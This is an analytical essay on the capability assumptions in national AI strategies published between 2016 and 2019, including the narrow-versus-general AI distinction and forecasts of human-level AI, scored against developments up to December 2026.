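# Capability assumptions in the national AI strategies of 2016 to 2019 and how they aged

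## The strategies and the AI they were written about

A national AI strategy is a document in which a government, or a group advising one, sets out how a country should fund, use and regulate artificial intelligence. The first ones appeared between 2016 and 2019, in the United States, China, Japan, Canada and several European countries. Governments and their advisers had to decide where to put research money, which skills to teach, what data to release and which workers to help. Those decisions depend on capability assumptions, which are beliefs about what AI can do, what it will do next, by what route, and with what effect on jobs. Some strategies state these assumptions, but readers have to infer the rest from the policies.

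The strategies all predate GPT-3 (2020), ChatGPT (2022) and the reasoning models that began to appear in 2024. As of December 2026, there is enough evidence to check many of their assumptions, but a few can't be checked yet because they concern dates as late as 2036.

### The documents

The United States published three reports in the last months of Barack Obama's presidency. The first, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), surveys the technology and the questions it raised for regulators, employers and the armed forces. The council coordinates science policy across federal agencies, and before it reported, the White House science office held five public workshops and collected 161 written comments. A companion volume, the council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), set priorities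 for federally funded research, mainly in areas that companies were unlikely to pay for. The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which covers the effects on jobs and wages, followed on 20 December, a month before the next administration took office. The Executive Office expected responding to these effects to be a challenge for "the next Administration and its successors".

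That administration kept the research plan. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) reprints the 2016 text almost unchanged, with new material in shaded boxes and one added strategy, on partnerships between government and industry. According to the White House, federal agencies take the plan's priorities into account when they draw up their budgets, so the assumptions about AI in the plan could affect federal spending.

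China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its plan on 20 July 2017, and the industry ministry followed in December with a three-year plan full of numbers. DigiChina, a project of the think tank New America, published English translations of both, the cabinet's plan as *Full Translation* (2017) and the ministry's as *Translation* (2018).

Britain produced three documents in about six months. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, an AI executive, wrote a review for the government on how to grow the country's AI industry. A select committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of parliament, held an inquiry. Ministers then agreed the AI Sector Deal, a package of funding and commitments, with industry. In France, the prime minister gave the job to Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, who led a six-month mission. *For a Meaningful Artificial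 Intelligence*, his report, proposed an industrial policy built on health, ecology, transport and defence. Germany's federal government adopted its strategy in November 2018. Canada's programme to fund research institutes and Japan's three-phase roadmap both dated from March 2017.

| Date | Document | Issuer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* | US National Science and Technology Council | Government report with recommendations |
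| October 2016 | Research and development plan | US National Science and Technology Council | Government research priorities |
| December 2016 | *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* | US Executive Office of the President | Government analysis with policy proposals |
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | China's State Council | Plan with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 |
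| October 2017 | Hall-Pesenti review | Two experts, for the UK government | Expert advice |
| December 2017 | Three-year action plan | China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Plan with numerical targets for 2020 |
| March 2018 | Villani report | Parliamentary mission under Villani, for the French prime minister | Parliamentary report |
| April 2018 | House of Lords report | Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | Parliamentary report |
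| April 2018 | AI Sector Deal | UK government with industry | Government policy |
| November 2018 | Federal AI strategy | German federal government | Government policy |
| June 2019 | Update of the research plan | US National Science and Technology Council | Government research priorities |

The last column helps establish what each document's statements are evidence of. The Lords report records what a committee of peers concluded after hearing witnesses, and ministers were free to disagree. Villani advised a prime minister who could have ignored his advice. The American research plan set objectives across the executive branch and left each agency to choose its own projects. A State Council target carried more weight than any of these, and a ministry had turned the 2020 goals into product specifications within five months.

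### The AI their authors could see

Much of the excitement came from the ImageNet challenge, a competition in labelling photographs. A program makes an error if the right label is missing from its five best guesses. The National Science and Technology Council reported that the best error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for a person. The human figure is less certain than it looks, because it comes largely from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who labelled test images himself. Even without that comparison, a sevenfold fall in four years was remarkable, and the council wrote that the pace had surprised experts.

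The technique behind it was deep learning. A deep network consists of many layers of simple units, and a computer adjusts the connections between them until the network's outputs match a set of examples. For photographs, the examples were labelled data, meaning pictures that people had marked with the right answer. Labelling was expensive, and people learn differently. The National Science and Technology Council pointed out in the research plan that a person can often recognise a new kind of thing after seeing only a few examples, and that children easily make sense of cluttered scenes that confused most machine vision systems.

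The other famous results came from games. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. The research plan listed this last among the occasions when machines had first outdone people, after chess in 1997, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, Atari video games in 2013, and image and speech recognition in 2015. It said such events were coming faster. It also classed AlphaGo as narrow AI, a system for one kind of task, and said that applying it to other problems would take significant re-engineering. That was a fair description in October 2016. By December 2017 DeepMind had a successor, AlphaZero, that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi with the same algorithm, though it needed separate training for each and could only play board games.

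Language lagged behind. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* noted in a footnote that early researchers had been wildly optimistic about machine translation, and that the technology had become usable only in the last several years and was "by no means fully fluent". People could talk to their phones and get a rough translation of a web page, but not much more. In June 2017, a month before China released its plan, researchers at Google published a network design called the transformer, which few policy people would have had reason to notice. The researchers meant it for translation, but nearly every large language model since has used some version of it.

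In most other fields, the strategies described promising tools that still needed human involvement. Experimental driverless cars were on American roads, with human monitors. In a test on images of lymph nodes, a program looking for breast cancer had an error rate of 7.5 percent and a pathologist 3.5 percent, but combining the two reduced it to 0.5 percent. The US Navy had tried a digital tutor for recruits learning to run computer systems, and those recruits frequently outperformed Navy experts with seven to ten years' experience. But each tutor was expensive to develop, and nobody had a repeatable method for making another. AI could also fail in strange ways, as when researchers constructed images that looked like random noise to a person but that a trained network labeled, with high confidence, as specific objects.

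The Chinese and French strategies described much the same technology from different positions. In DigiChina's translation, the State Council claimed that China led the world in voice and visual recognition but conceded that it lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Villani listed translation, driverless cars and cancer detection as products of the new era. Many of the people who wrote strategies in 2018 had already been surprised by AI once. Villani admitted that he and many of his peers had "deeply underestimated" it when he was a young mathematician in the 1990s.

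A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then do many tasks that a user describes in words. Google released an early relative, BERT, in October 2018, and OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. It could also translate and summarise a little, though badly, without having been trained specifically to do either. The National Science and Technology Council's update to the American strategy came out four months later. The recent achievements it mentioned were classifying genetic sequences, managing radio spectrum, interpreting medical images and grading cancers, and it described much of the progress as being in "specialized, well-defined tasks". It placed natural language processing among the areas that needed research "beyond ML" (machine learning). That looked wrong within a year,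 though the council had asked for public comments in September 2018, before either model was out.

### What came next

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. It was the same kind of model as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times larger and trained on far more text. A user could type three English sentences with their French translations, add a fourth sentence in English, and the model would supply the French. This is called few-shot learning, because the model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training or a labelled data set for that task.

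ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. OpenAI had further trained a successor of GPT-3 to follow instructions and hold a conversation, using answers written by people and their ratings of its output. It offered the result free on the web. The underlying ability was only moderately new, but it reached a much larger audience than before. By one widely quoted estimate, the service had 100 million users within about two months.

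The first reasoning models were OpenAI's o1, in September 2024, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in January 2025. Developers make a reasoning model by rewarding a language model over many attempts for reaching correct answers, typically in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. The model learns to write out long reasoning before it answers and to backtrack when a step goes wrong. Using more computation per question while it reasons usually improves the answer.

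By December 2026 a single leading model can write software, analyse documents, carry on research and operate other programs for hours with little supervision.

### Reading an assumption and scoring it

The 2016 research plan lists several of its assumptions in one paragraph, but more often the reader has to infer them from a policy. American officials proposed to regulate AI chiefly through the existing rules for cars, aircraft and other products, which makes sense if AI arrives as a component of such products. Targets can contain assumptions too. A ministry that asks for 96 percent accuracy in speech recognition by 2020 is acting as if engineers can get there by then.

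Inferring beliefs from policies invites hindsight, since it is easy to attribute a foolish belief to someone who never held it. One can guard against this by attributing only the weakest belief that would make the policy reasonable. For instance, a government that pays for retraining need only expect that some people will have to change jobs, not that there will be mass unemployment.

Forecasts of what will happen need separate treatment from targets, which are outcomes a government wants to bring about. A country can miss a target because the money ran out or a rival cut off its supply of chips, even if its assumption about AI was sound. It can also meet a target for industry revenue while the technology develops in a way officials did not foresee.

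Hedged language is harder to score. In its summary, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (December 2016) said that the evidence did not allow specific predictions, and it described a range of outcomes from no large new effect to a serious shock in the job market. Almost nothing could have refuted that, so it earns no credit for having held up. The report did make one claim that could be right or wrong, which was that drivers, cashiers and some other workers were likely to see their jobs displaced or restructured.

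Each assumption gets one of four verdicts as of December 2026. It has *held* if events bore it out, by its date if it had one. It has *failed* if events contradicted it or its date passed without the predicted change. It is *partly right* if some of it was right and some wrong, for example if it had the direction of change right but the method wrong. It is *not yet due* if its date lies ahead and nothing has settled the matter, even if the evidence already leans one way. A forecast for the 20 years after October 2016 runs until October 2036. The verdicts apply to the assumptions, not to the competence of the writers, who were often repeating what most experts believed.

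China's industry ministry wanted products that could translate between Chinese and English with more than 85 percent accuracy by 2020, in DigiChina's translation. This was a target rather than a forecast, but it assumed that within three years software could translate between the two languages well enough for ordinary commercial use. In March 2018 Microsoft researchers reported Chinese-to-English translations of news sentences that bilingual judges rated equal to professional work. Other researchers soon found that judges preferred the human versions when they read whole documents. But commercial use requires much less than parity with professionals, and translation software was good enough for it before the deadline, so the assumption held. Whether China met the 85 percent target is probably impossible to determine, because the ministry didn't specify a test or define accuracy.

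In the same passage, the ministry also assumed that translation and voice assistance would always be done by different systems. It listed them as separate products, each with its own targets. General language models now do both, so this assumption needs to be assessed separately.

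## Narrow AI and general AI as separate things

Between 2016 and 2019, most governments expected AI to arrive as many systems, each for one kind of task. China's industry ministry, for example, planned for translation software and voice assistants as separate products. These governments regarded a system that could do nearly everything as a separate and distant prospect.

The National Science and Technology Council described this distinction most fully in the White House report of October 2016. It defined narrow AI as AI that addresses specific application areas, such as strategic games, translation, driverless cars and image recognition. General AI would be a system whose apparently intelligent behaviour was at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. The council saw a "broad chasm" between the two. It wrote that decades of attempts to reach general AI by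 expanding narrow solutions had made little headway, and it warned readers against taking success at one task as a sign that much broader abilities were near.

The council gave the technical reason in a footnote, which described narrow AI as a set of separate problems rather than a single technique. Engineers solved each problem with a shared toolkit plus some algorithms specific to it. Because every application appeared to need its own methods, nobody could generalise one solution into broadly intelligent behaviour. A Go program, for example, contains a representation of the board and a search through possible moves, neither of which helps with reading an X-ray.

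Two pages later, the council complicated this distinction by describing machine learning as a general approach to solving many different problems, given data about them. Its example was an online company that collects past log-ins, marks each one as fraudulent or not, and derives a rule for judging new ones. The same method would work on X-rays, but it would need different data and would produce a program that couldn't judge log-ins. So in 2016 people were already using a fairly general method, though every program they made with it was narrow.

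The companion volume, NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, added evidence that AI needed far more examples than people did to learn a task. NITRD is the federal programme that coordinates computing research, and its office drafted the plan for the council. Image recognition took thousands of labelled examples where a person needs a few. The gap was even larger in Go, where a master has played a few thousand games but a person would need hundreds of years to play as many as AlphaGo did in training. NITRD also warned that most ways of getting people and AI to work together were "point solutions" for one environment, platform and goal, and that building one for every application would not scale. It wanted researchers to compare general systems, which would take less effort to build and would switch more easily between uses, with collections of specialised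 ones, each of which might do its own job better.

### The hoped-for third wave

NITRD divided the history of AI into three waves. In the first, which peaked in the 1980s, researchers wrote experts' knowledge as if-then rules. The resulting programs could reason about well-defined problems but could not learn or deal with uncertainty. In the second, from the 2000s, machine learning became the main approach because of more data, cheap parallel computing and better techniques. It produced speech recognition, spam filters and usable translation.

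NITRD thought that a possible third wave of AI was just beginning, with "explanatory and general AI technologies". These systems would build models that explain some class of real-world events. They would also talk naturally with people, reason about unfamiliar tasks and let users correct them. The explanatory models might give a system something like understanding, which could then make it more general. NITRD hedged almost all of this, but it did expect explanation to help bring about generality, and both to come from something beyond the machine learning of the day.

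DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, described the same three waves of AI, and in September 2018 it announced a campaign of more than $2 billion to bring about the third. In 2019, the National Science and Technology Council listed explainability and commonsense reasoning among the campaign's aims.

As of December 2026, the third-wave assumption is partly right. Systems can now converse, take on unfamiliar tasks and generalise from past experience, but they use second-wave methods on a much larger scale and lack the expected ability to explain their answers reliably. A language model can readily generate reasons for an answer, but these may not match the calculation that produced it, and developers still can't fully explain that calculation.

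### The same line elsewhere

The House of Lords committee distinguished narrow from general AI in much the same way. *AI in the UK*, published in April 2018, defined general AI as a machine able to think with, or at least convincingly simulate, all of a person's intellectual capacities. The report used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow AI unless it stated otherwise. Citing evidence from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, the peers wrote that general AI had seen "little to no progress". The report opens with an imagined day in which different products do different tasks: an assistant with a lifelike voice gets a job done, an algorithm stocks the supermarket, the car picks relaxing music, the television suggests a film and the house starts the washing machine.

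Germany's federal strategy of November 2018 distinguished "strong" AI, which has intellectual abilities equal to or greater than a person's, from "weak" AI, which solves specific problems. The government said its policy concerned weak AI. It then divided the field into automated proof, knowledge-based systems, pattern recognition, robotics and human-machine interaction.

Villani described AI as a programme to understand and reproduce human cognition, which sounds like general AI. But that ambition didn't affect what he asked the government to do. He based his policy on applications in particular sectors, and he treated the Singularity, the idea that machines will far surpass human intelligence, as a myth that fed people's fears.

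Researchers mostly agreed with the officials. NITRD's *AI RFI Responses* (2018) includes a submission from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the largest society of AI researchers. The association complained that AlphaGo and IBM's quiz program Watson had created a "false perception" that AI possessed general, transferable intelligence. It also named common sense as an unsolved problem. Neither supervised learning from text nor hand-written knowledge bases had yet provided it, and the association thought supervised learning would need labelled data sets of commonsense situations. It submitted its response on 26 October 2018, about two weeks after Google's researchers had described BERT.

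The National Science and Technology Council updated its 2016 plan in June 2019 without mentioning GPT-2. The only page on OpenAI's website that it cited was an analysis of how fast the computation used in AI was growing, which in hindsight was the more useful clue. The council reprinted the 2016 passage on narrow and general AI but left out the one on the three waves. It also reprinted a list of open problems in language processing, including real-time dialogue, working out what a speaker wants, choosing the right register, recovering from misunderstandings, generalising across languages and recognising emotion. A single model now does all of these, at least in the more widely used languages. But GPT-2 did most of them badly or not at all, and OpenAI had at first released only a small version.

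The terms "narrow AI" and "general AI" were still in use after ChatGPT's release. In a briefing for a debate in July 2023, the House of Lords Library (2023) repeated a definition of narrow AI as a tool for a specific task that "cannot adapt to perform another task". Many of the peers had probably already tried a program, such as ChatGPT, that fitted neither this definition nor the one for general AI.

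### The premise that failed

Put in steps, the argument for the chasm runs roughly as follows:

1. Every successful AI system so far does one kind of task.
2. Each of them needed methods, and usually labelled data, chosen for that task.
3. Future systems will be the same, because nothing that a machine could learn would carry over to most other tasks.
4. So stretching a narrow system, or adding more of them, will not lead to general AI.
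5. General AI therefore needs a different kind of method, which nobody has yet.

The claims about existing systems were mostly fair in 2016, although engineers were already reusing networks trained on photographs for other image tasks. The National Science and Technology Council assumed that future systems would have the same limits. It gave no separate argument for this and wrote only of an "apparent need" for specific methods. The assumption was a reasonable guess after sixty years of experience, but it was wrong, because what systems learned from predicting text carried over to a great many other tasks.

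Predicting the next word is a very narrow task. Engineers had used it for years in speech recognition and phone keyboards, and few of them thought it could lead to anything general. Researchers widened what these systems could do largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, which is close to the approach that the council had reported was making little headway. The assumption that each application needs its own methods has therefore failed. Whether a chasm remains between narrow and general AI depends on how the resulting systems perform.

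### How predicting text produced many skills

Training begins with a very large collection of text, which a program cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then looks up the token that did come next and computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that token. If the network gave it a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69. If the probability was only 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The program adjusts all the network's connections slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over billions of tokens.

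Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains every correct answer needed for training. This removed the bottleneck that NITRD had described for images.

The network learns many skills because its training text is varied. Knowing geography helps it predict the word after "The capital of Denmark is", and being able to translate helps on a page that gives a sentence in French and then in English. Recognising whether a critic enjoyed a film helps it predict the star rating at the end of the review, and arithmetic helps with a worked sum. No programmer lists these tasks. A network that improves at any of them makes smaller errors on the documents that involve it, so training pushes the network towards all of them at once. Small networks mostly pick up grammar and common phrases, while larger ones have room for rarer patterns. As networks grow, their error falls in a regular way that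 researchers call a scaling law.

Many documents also repeat a pattern, as glossaries, price lists and exam papers do. A network predicts them better if it detects the pattern and continues it. Much of few-shot learning probably comes from this, since the most likely continuation of a list of questions and answers is another answer in the same style. In the council's account, the problem-specific part had to be in the algorithm, but it is now in the prompt.

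### What GPT-3 could and could not do

Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann, Nick Ryder and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on a large scale in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They trained eight models of the same basic design, ranging from 125 million adjustable connections to 175 billion in the largest, GPT-3. They trained each on about 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some books and Wikipedia. They then gave the models dozens of existing tests in three ways: with only an instruction, with one example, or with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. They didn't retrain the models for any of the tests. They compared the results with the scores of earlier systems, many of which had trained on thousands of labelled examples for the test in question.

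| Test | GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 86.4% | 68.0%, previous best |
| Trivia questions, without looking anything up (TriviaQA) | 71.2% | 68.0%, a system trained for the task that could search documents |
| Mixed language understanding (SuperGLUE) | 71.8 | 89.0, best system trained for the tasks |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 100% | |
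| Adding three-digit numbers | 80.2% | |
| Adding five-digit numbers | 9.3% | |
| Judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (WiC) | 49.4% | 50%, guessing |

The top two rows are hard to reconcile with the council's footnote, because one network with no training specific to either task beat systems that had it. Larger models also gained more from seeing examples in the prompt. In another experiment, people trying to tell short news articles by GPT-3 from real ones were right about 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

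But GPT-3 did no better than chance on the word-sense test, and it did poorly on some reading comprehension tests and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues reported that it repeated itself and lost coherence in long passages, and had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. On SuperGLUE it only slightly beat a version of BERT trained for the tasks and was far behind the best specialised system. NITRD's suspicion that specialised systems might perform better at their own tasks was still sound in 2020.

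GPT-3 had read so much of the web that it could have simply memorised the tests. Brown and colleagues checked for this, partly because a bug had left some test material in the training data and retraining would have cost too much. They rescored the model on questions with no overlap and found little difference for most of the tests. They also searched the training data for the three-digit addition problems and found fewer than one percent of them. They left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training. The answer makes little difference to the council's argument, because a system that recognises thousands of tasks isn't narrow, even if it met them all in training.

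A similar advance with images followed within a year. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), by Alec Radford, Jong Wook Kim, Chris Hallacy and colleagues, described CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. CLIP could then sort ImageNet photographs into categories that a user named in words. It was as accurate as a well-known network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs, without using any of those labels. Yet it read handwritten digits with only 88 percent accuracy, which much simpler programs had surpassed decades before.

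NITRD's contrast between machines and people still partly holds. GPT-3 needs only a few examples when it is used, but it had already been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Machines still learn much less from each example than people do, but they became able to do most of this inefficient learning once, in advance, and then apply it to many tasks.

### What instruction training and reasoning added

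GPT-3 was awkward to use because it continued documents, so it might follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Xu Jiang and colleagues at OpenAI described a remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors wrote good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt. The researchers trained a second network to predict these rankings and used its predictions as a reward for further training.

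People preferred the responses of a model trained in this way to the original GPT-3's, even when the new model was less than a hundredth of the size. Nearly all of the training prompts were in English, but the model also got better at following instructions in other languages and answering questions about code. A few tens of thousands of prompts, which in 2016 might have been enough data to train a single image classifier, made a range of skills easier to use, though the skills came mostly from the earlier training on text.

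By 2023 the specialised systems were losing their advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 with the best results on seven standard tests, including results from systems trained for a particular test, and GPT-4 scored higher on six. One of the six was HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, so it is relevant to the common sense that the researchers' association had found missing. When Rowan Zellers and colleagues introduced the test in 2019, people scored above 95 percent and the best models below 48. GPT-3 reached 79.3 percent with examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 reached 95.3. A multiple-choice test can't establish that a model has common sense in general. Still, the association had expected progress to need labelled data about commonsense situations and long collaboration with psychologists and social scientists,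 but most of this progress came from larger models and more text.

Reinforcement learning then addressed another weakness. GPT-3 had to produce the answer to a sum more or less at once, which is one reason it failed on longer sums, whereas a reasoning model can work through the steps first. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a language model that DeepSeek trained further using only rewards for correct answers and a required format, with no worked solutions. The model's score on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent during training.

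Reinforcement learning brought back some of the specialisation that text prediction had removed. It requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones, which is easy in mathematics and programming and much harder for an essay or a business plan. Developers now build many practice environments for particular kinds of work, such as using a spreadsheet or repairing a software library. A 2016 official might recognise this as problem-specific engineering, but it all goes into one model, and some of what the model learns in one environment helps it in others.

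### What the distinction still gets right

The council's 2016 warning against inferring broad ability from one success is still good advice. A person who can solve hard algebra problems can almost certainly read a clock, but the same inference is unsafe for AI. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Two months later, Alek Safar's *ClockBench* (2025) reported that people read analogue clocks correctly 89.1 percent of the time, while the best of eleven models did so 13.3 percent of the time. Newer models may well do better at clocks, but that would need to be tested.

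Uneven ability causes practical problems because users can't easily tell which tasks an AI system will fail at. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Edward McFowland, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, reports an experiment with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better results. The researchers also chose a task that looked similar but was beyond GPT-4's ability. On that task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. GPT-4 is now an old model, but it isn't clear when this problem will end.

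Physical skill is further behind. *RT-2* (Brohan et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) describes a model that learned from web text and images and was also trained to control a robot arm. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for an earlier robot model without the web training. It could work out which object on a table might serve as a hammer. But it learned no new movements from the web and could only recombine those in its robot data. There is no store of recorded movement comparable to the world's written text, so robots can only partly rely on the approach that worked for language, which was to learn from a large body of existing data.

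The council described a chasm between systems that each do one kind of task and a system that does them all. These weaknesses are gaps within single systems that already do many kinds of task, so they count against any claim that general AI has arrived but do not show that the chasm still exists.

### Current systems and the 2016 definition

The White House report defines general AI more exactly than most, and its definition requires only "apparently intelligent behavior". Whether a model really understands anything therefore doesn't matter, and neither does its inability to fold laundry, to the extent that this failing is physical rather than cognitive. NITRD and the Lords committee set somewhat different conditions.

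| Condition for general AI | Set by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour at least as advanced as a person's | National Science and Technology Council | Met for many tasks done at a computer |
| The full range of cognitive tasks | National Science and Technology Council | Not met |
| Transfer of knowledge between domains | NITRD | Largely met |
| Interactive learning from experience and from people | NITRD | Partly met, mostly within a single piece of work |
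| Intellectually indistinguishable from a human being | *AI in the UK* | Not met |

Interactive learning is perhaps the least obvious of these. A model can take correction during a task and keep notes for later, but its weights normally stay fixed between rounds of training. A new employee who makes a mistake in the first week has usually stopped making it by the third month, while a model in the same job depends on its notes or on its developer to train a new version.

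The vaguest part of the definition is the person a system is compared with. The council did not specify whether it meant an average adult or an expert in each field, and in 2016 it hardly needed to, since no system came close to either. The best models would now outperform an average adult on most written tasks, probably by a wide margin, but how they compared with experts would depend on the field. For now, they do not meet the definition by either standard, because the phrase "full range" excludes a system with even a few serious gaps, however well it does elsewhere.

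## Human-level AI as decades away

In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council defined general AI and forecast when it would arrive. The council expected a long wait and argued that fears about very powerful AI should therefore have little influence on policy. The forecast runs until October 2036, so it is too early to judge. But the evidence behind it is on record, experts have revised their own forecasts several times since, and governments have tried policies that fit badly with the council's argument.

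### Four dates in one report

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* has statements about timing in four separate places.

| Statement | Place in the report | Meaning in years |
|---|---|---|
| Broad intelligence at or above the human level is "very unlikely" in the next 20 years | Cover letter | Very unlikely before October 2036 |
| General AI is at least decades away | Main text | Not before about 2036 |
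| Expert opinion runs from 2030 to centuries from now | Footnote to the main text | Within 14 years, for the earliest experts |
| Half of the researchers in a survey thought general AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040 | Chapter on monitoring progress | As likely as not within 24 years |

John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, signed the cover letter. They did not give a probability for "very unlikely". A 2015 directive for American intelligence analysts defines the phrase as a probability of 5 to 20 percent, and a reader in Washington would probably have understood it in roughly that way.

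The council attributed the main-text date to a consensus among private-sector experts and said that it agreed with them, but it cited no poll and named no experts. The claim of a consensus was partly right, since most experts who spoke publicly did say that human-level AI was decades away. But if the footnote is right that some experts expected general AI as early as 2030, the consensus can't have been complete. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, one of the leading laboratories, was among the dissenters. On his blog at the end of 2011, he gave a probability distribution for human-level AI that peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028, and said that he was leaving it unchanged from earlier years.

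The council leaned towards late dates because the field had a history of excessive optimism. Herbert Simon, one of its pioneers, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. In another footnote, the council cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI within the next 20 years. It also cited a broader study of technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip.

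All this is good evidence that people can't predict when general AI will arrive, but weaker evidence that it is far away. If long-range forecasts are nearly worthless, the council should have trusted its own 20-year forecast no more than anyone else's, and it would have done better to give a wide range of dates than to call general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years.

### What the survey asked

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, reported the survey behind the 2040 date in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They sent their questions to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", a term they used instead of "general AI" and defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years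 by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of it, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
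| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All respondents (medians) | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The council's paraphrase is accurate on the main point, but Müller and Bostrom's median excludes seven people who answered that the chance of human-level AI would never reach 50 percent. Including them could only have made the median date later.

The council also wrote that 80 percent of respondents believed human-level general AI would eventually arrive, but Müller and Bostrom's paper does not report this result. The nearest figure comes from a question about which research approaches would help most, where 17.8 percent chose "no method will ever contribute to this aim". That leaves about 82 percent, so the council's number is a fair guess at what respondents thought.

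Calling the respondents "AI researchers" was a bigger exaggeration. More than two-fifths of them had attended conferences for people who wanted the field to return to general intelligence, and another quarter came from a philosophy conference. Only 55 belonged to the other two groups, which mostly did technical work and gave 2050. Some sceptics refused to take part, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't answered and got three more replies. These didn't suggest that the majority who never answered expected later dates, but three replies are too few to show much.

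The survey's standard also differed from the council's. A machine could do most professions as well as a typical person without matching people across the full range of cognitive tasks, as the council's definition required. But many professions also involve physical work, which the council's definition leaves out.

Even on the most cautious reading, the survey doesn't fit the cover letter's "very unlikely" for 2036. The medians for all respondents are a 10 percent chance by 2022 and a 50 percent chance by 2040, and a straight line between those points gives about 41 percent for 2036. The same calculation for the most-cited authors gives about 28 percent. These figures are rough, because the medians combine different people's answers and a forecast need not follow a straight line. But both are well above the range that "very unlikely" normally covers. The council warned that the survey's predictions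 were highly uncertain, which justifies giving them less weight but not replacing them with a more confident forecast.

The survey was also old by the time the council used it. The first invitations went out in November 2012, weeks after a deep network won the ImageNet challenge by a wide margin. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most, 47.9 percent of respondents chose cognitive science. Neural networks, faster hardware and large data sets, which today's models mainly rely on, each got less than 40 percent.

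### The president, the Lords and Villani

Barack Obama was vaguer than his officials in an interview with *Wired* at about the time of the report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, quotes part of the interview in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Obama thought that people would see general intelligence coming "over the course of three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are", if it came at all, and that later generations could then work out what to do. Counting from 2016, that means 2046 to 2066. He had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers.

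The other strategies are harder to test. The Lords committee's remark about the lack of progress describes research up to 2018 and doesn't predict when it would succeed. Villani's dismissal of the Singularity doesn't say when machines might match human abilities. But both concentrated on narrow AI, which would have made little sense if they had expected general AI within about ten years.

### What the White House heard in 2016

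The council could also draw on the 161 comments from the public consultation, which the White House (2016) released on 6 September, five weeks before the report. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) includes submissions from companies, learned societies and individuals, among them a worried truck driver and a man who said he welcomed his new artificial overlords.

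The people who worried most about advanced AI largely agreed on timing with those who thought the worry absurd. Bostrom, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, said human-level AI might be possible in the decades to come, and that current systems might not threaten society on a large scale for decades. Andrew Critch of MIRI cited surveys with median estimates between 2040 and 2050 and called them highly uncertain. OpenAI, then less than a year old, placed the problem of aligning AI with its users' values in "the very long term".

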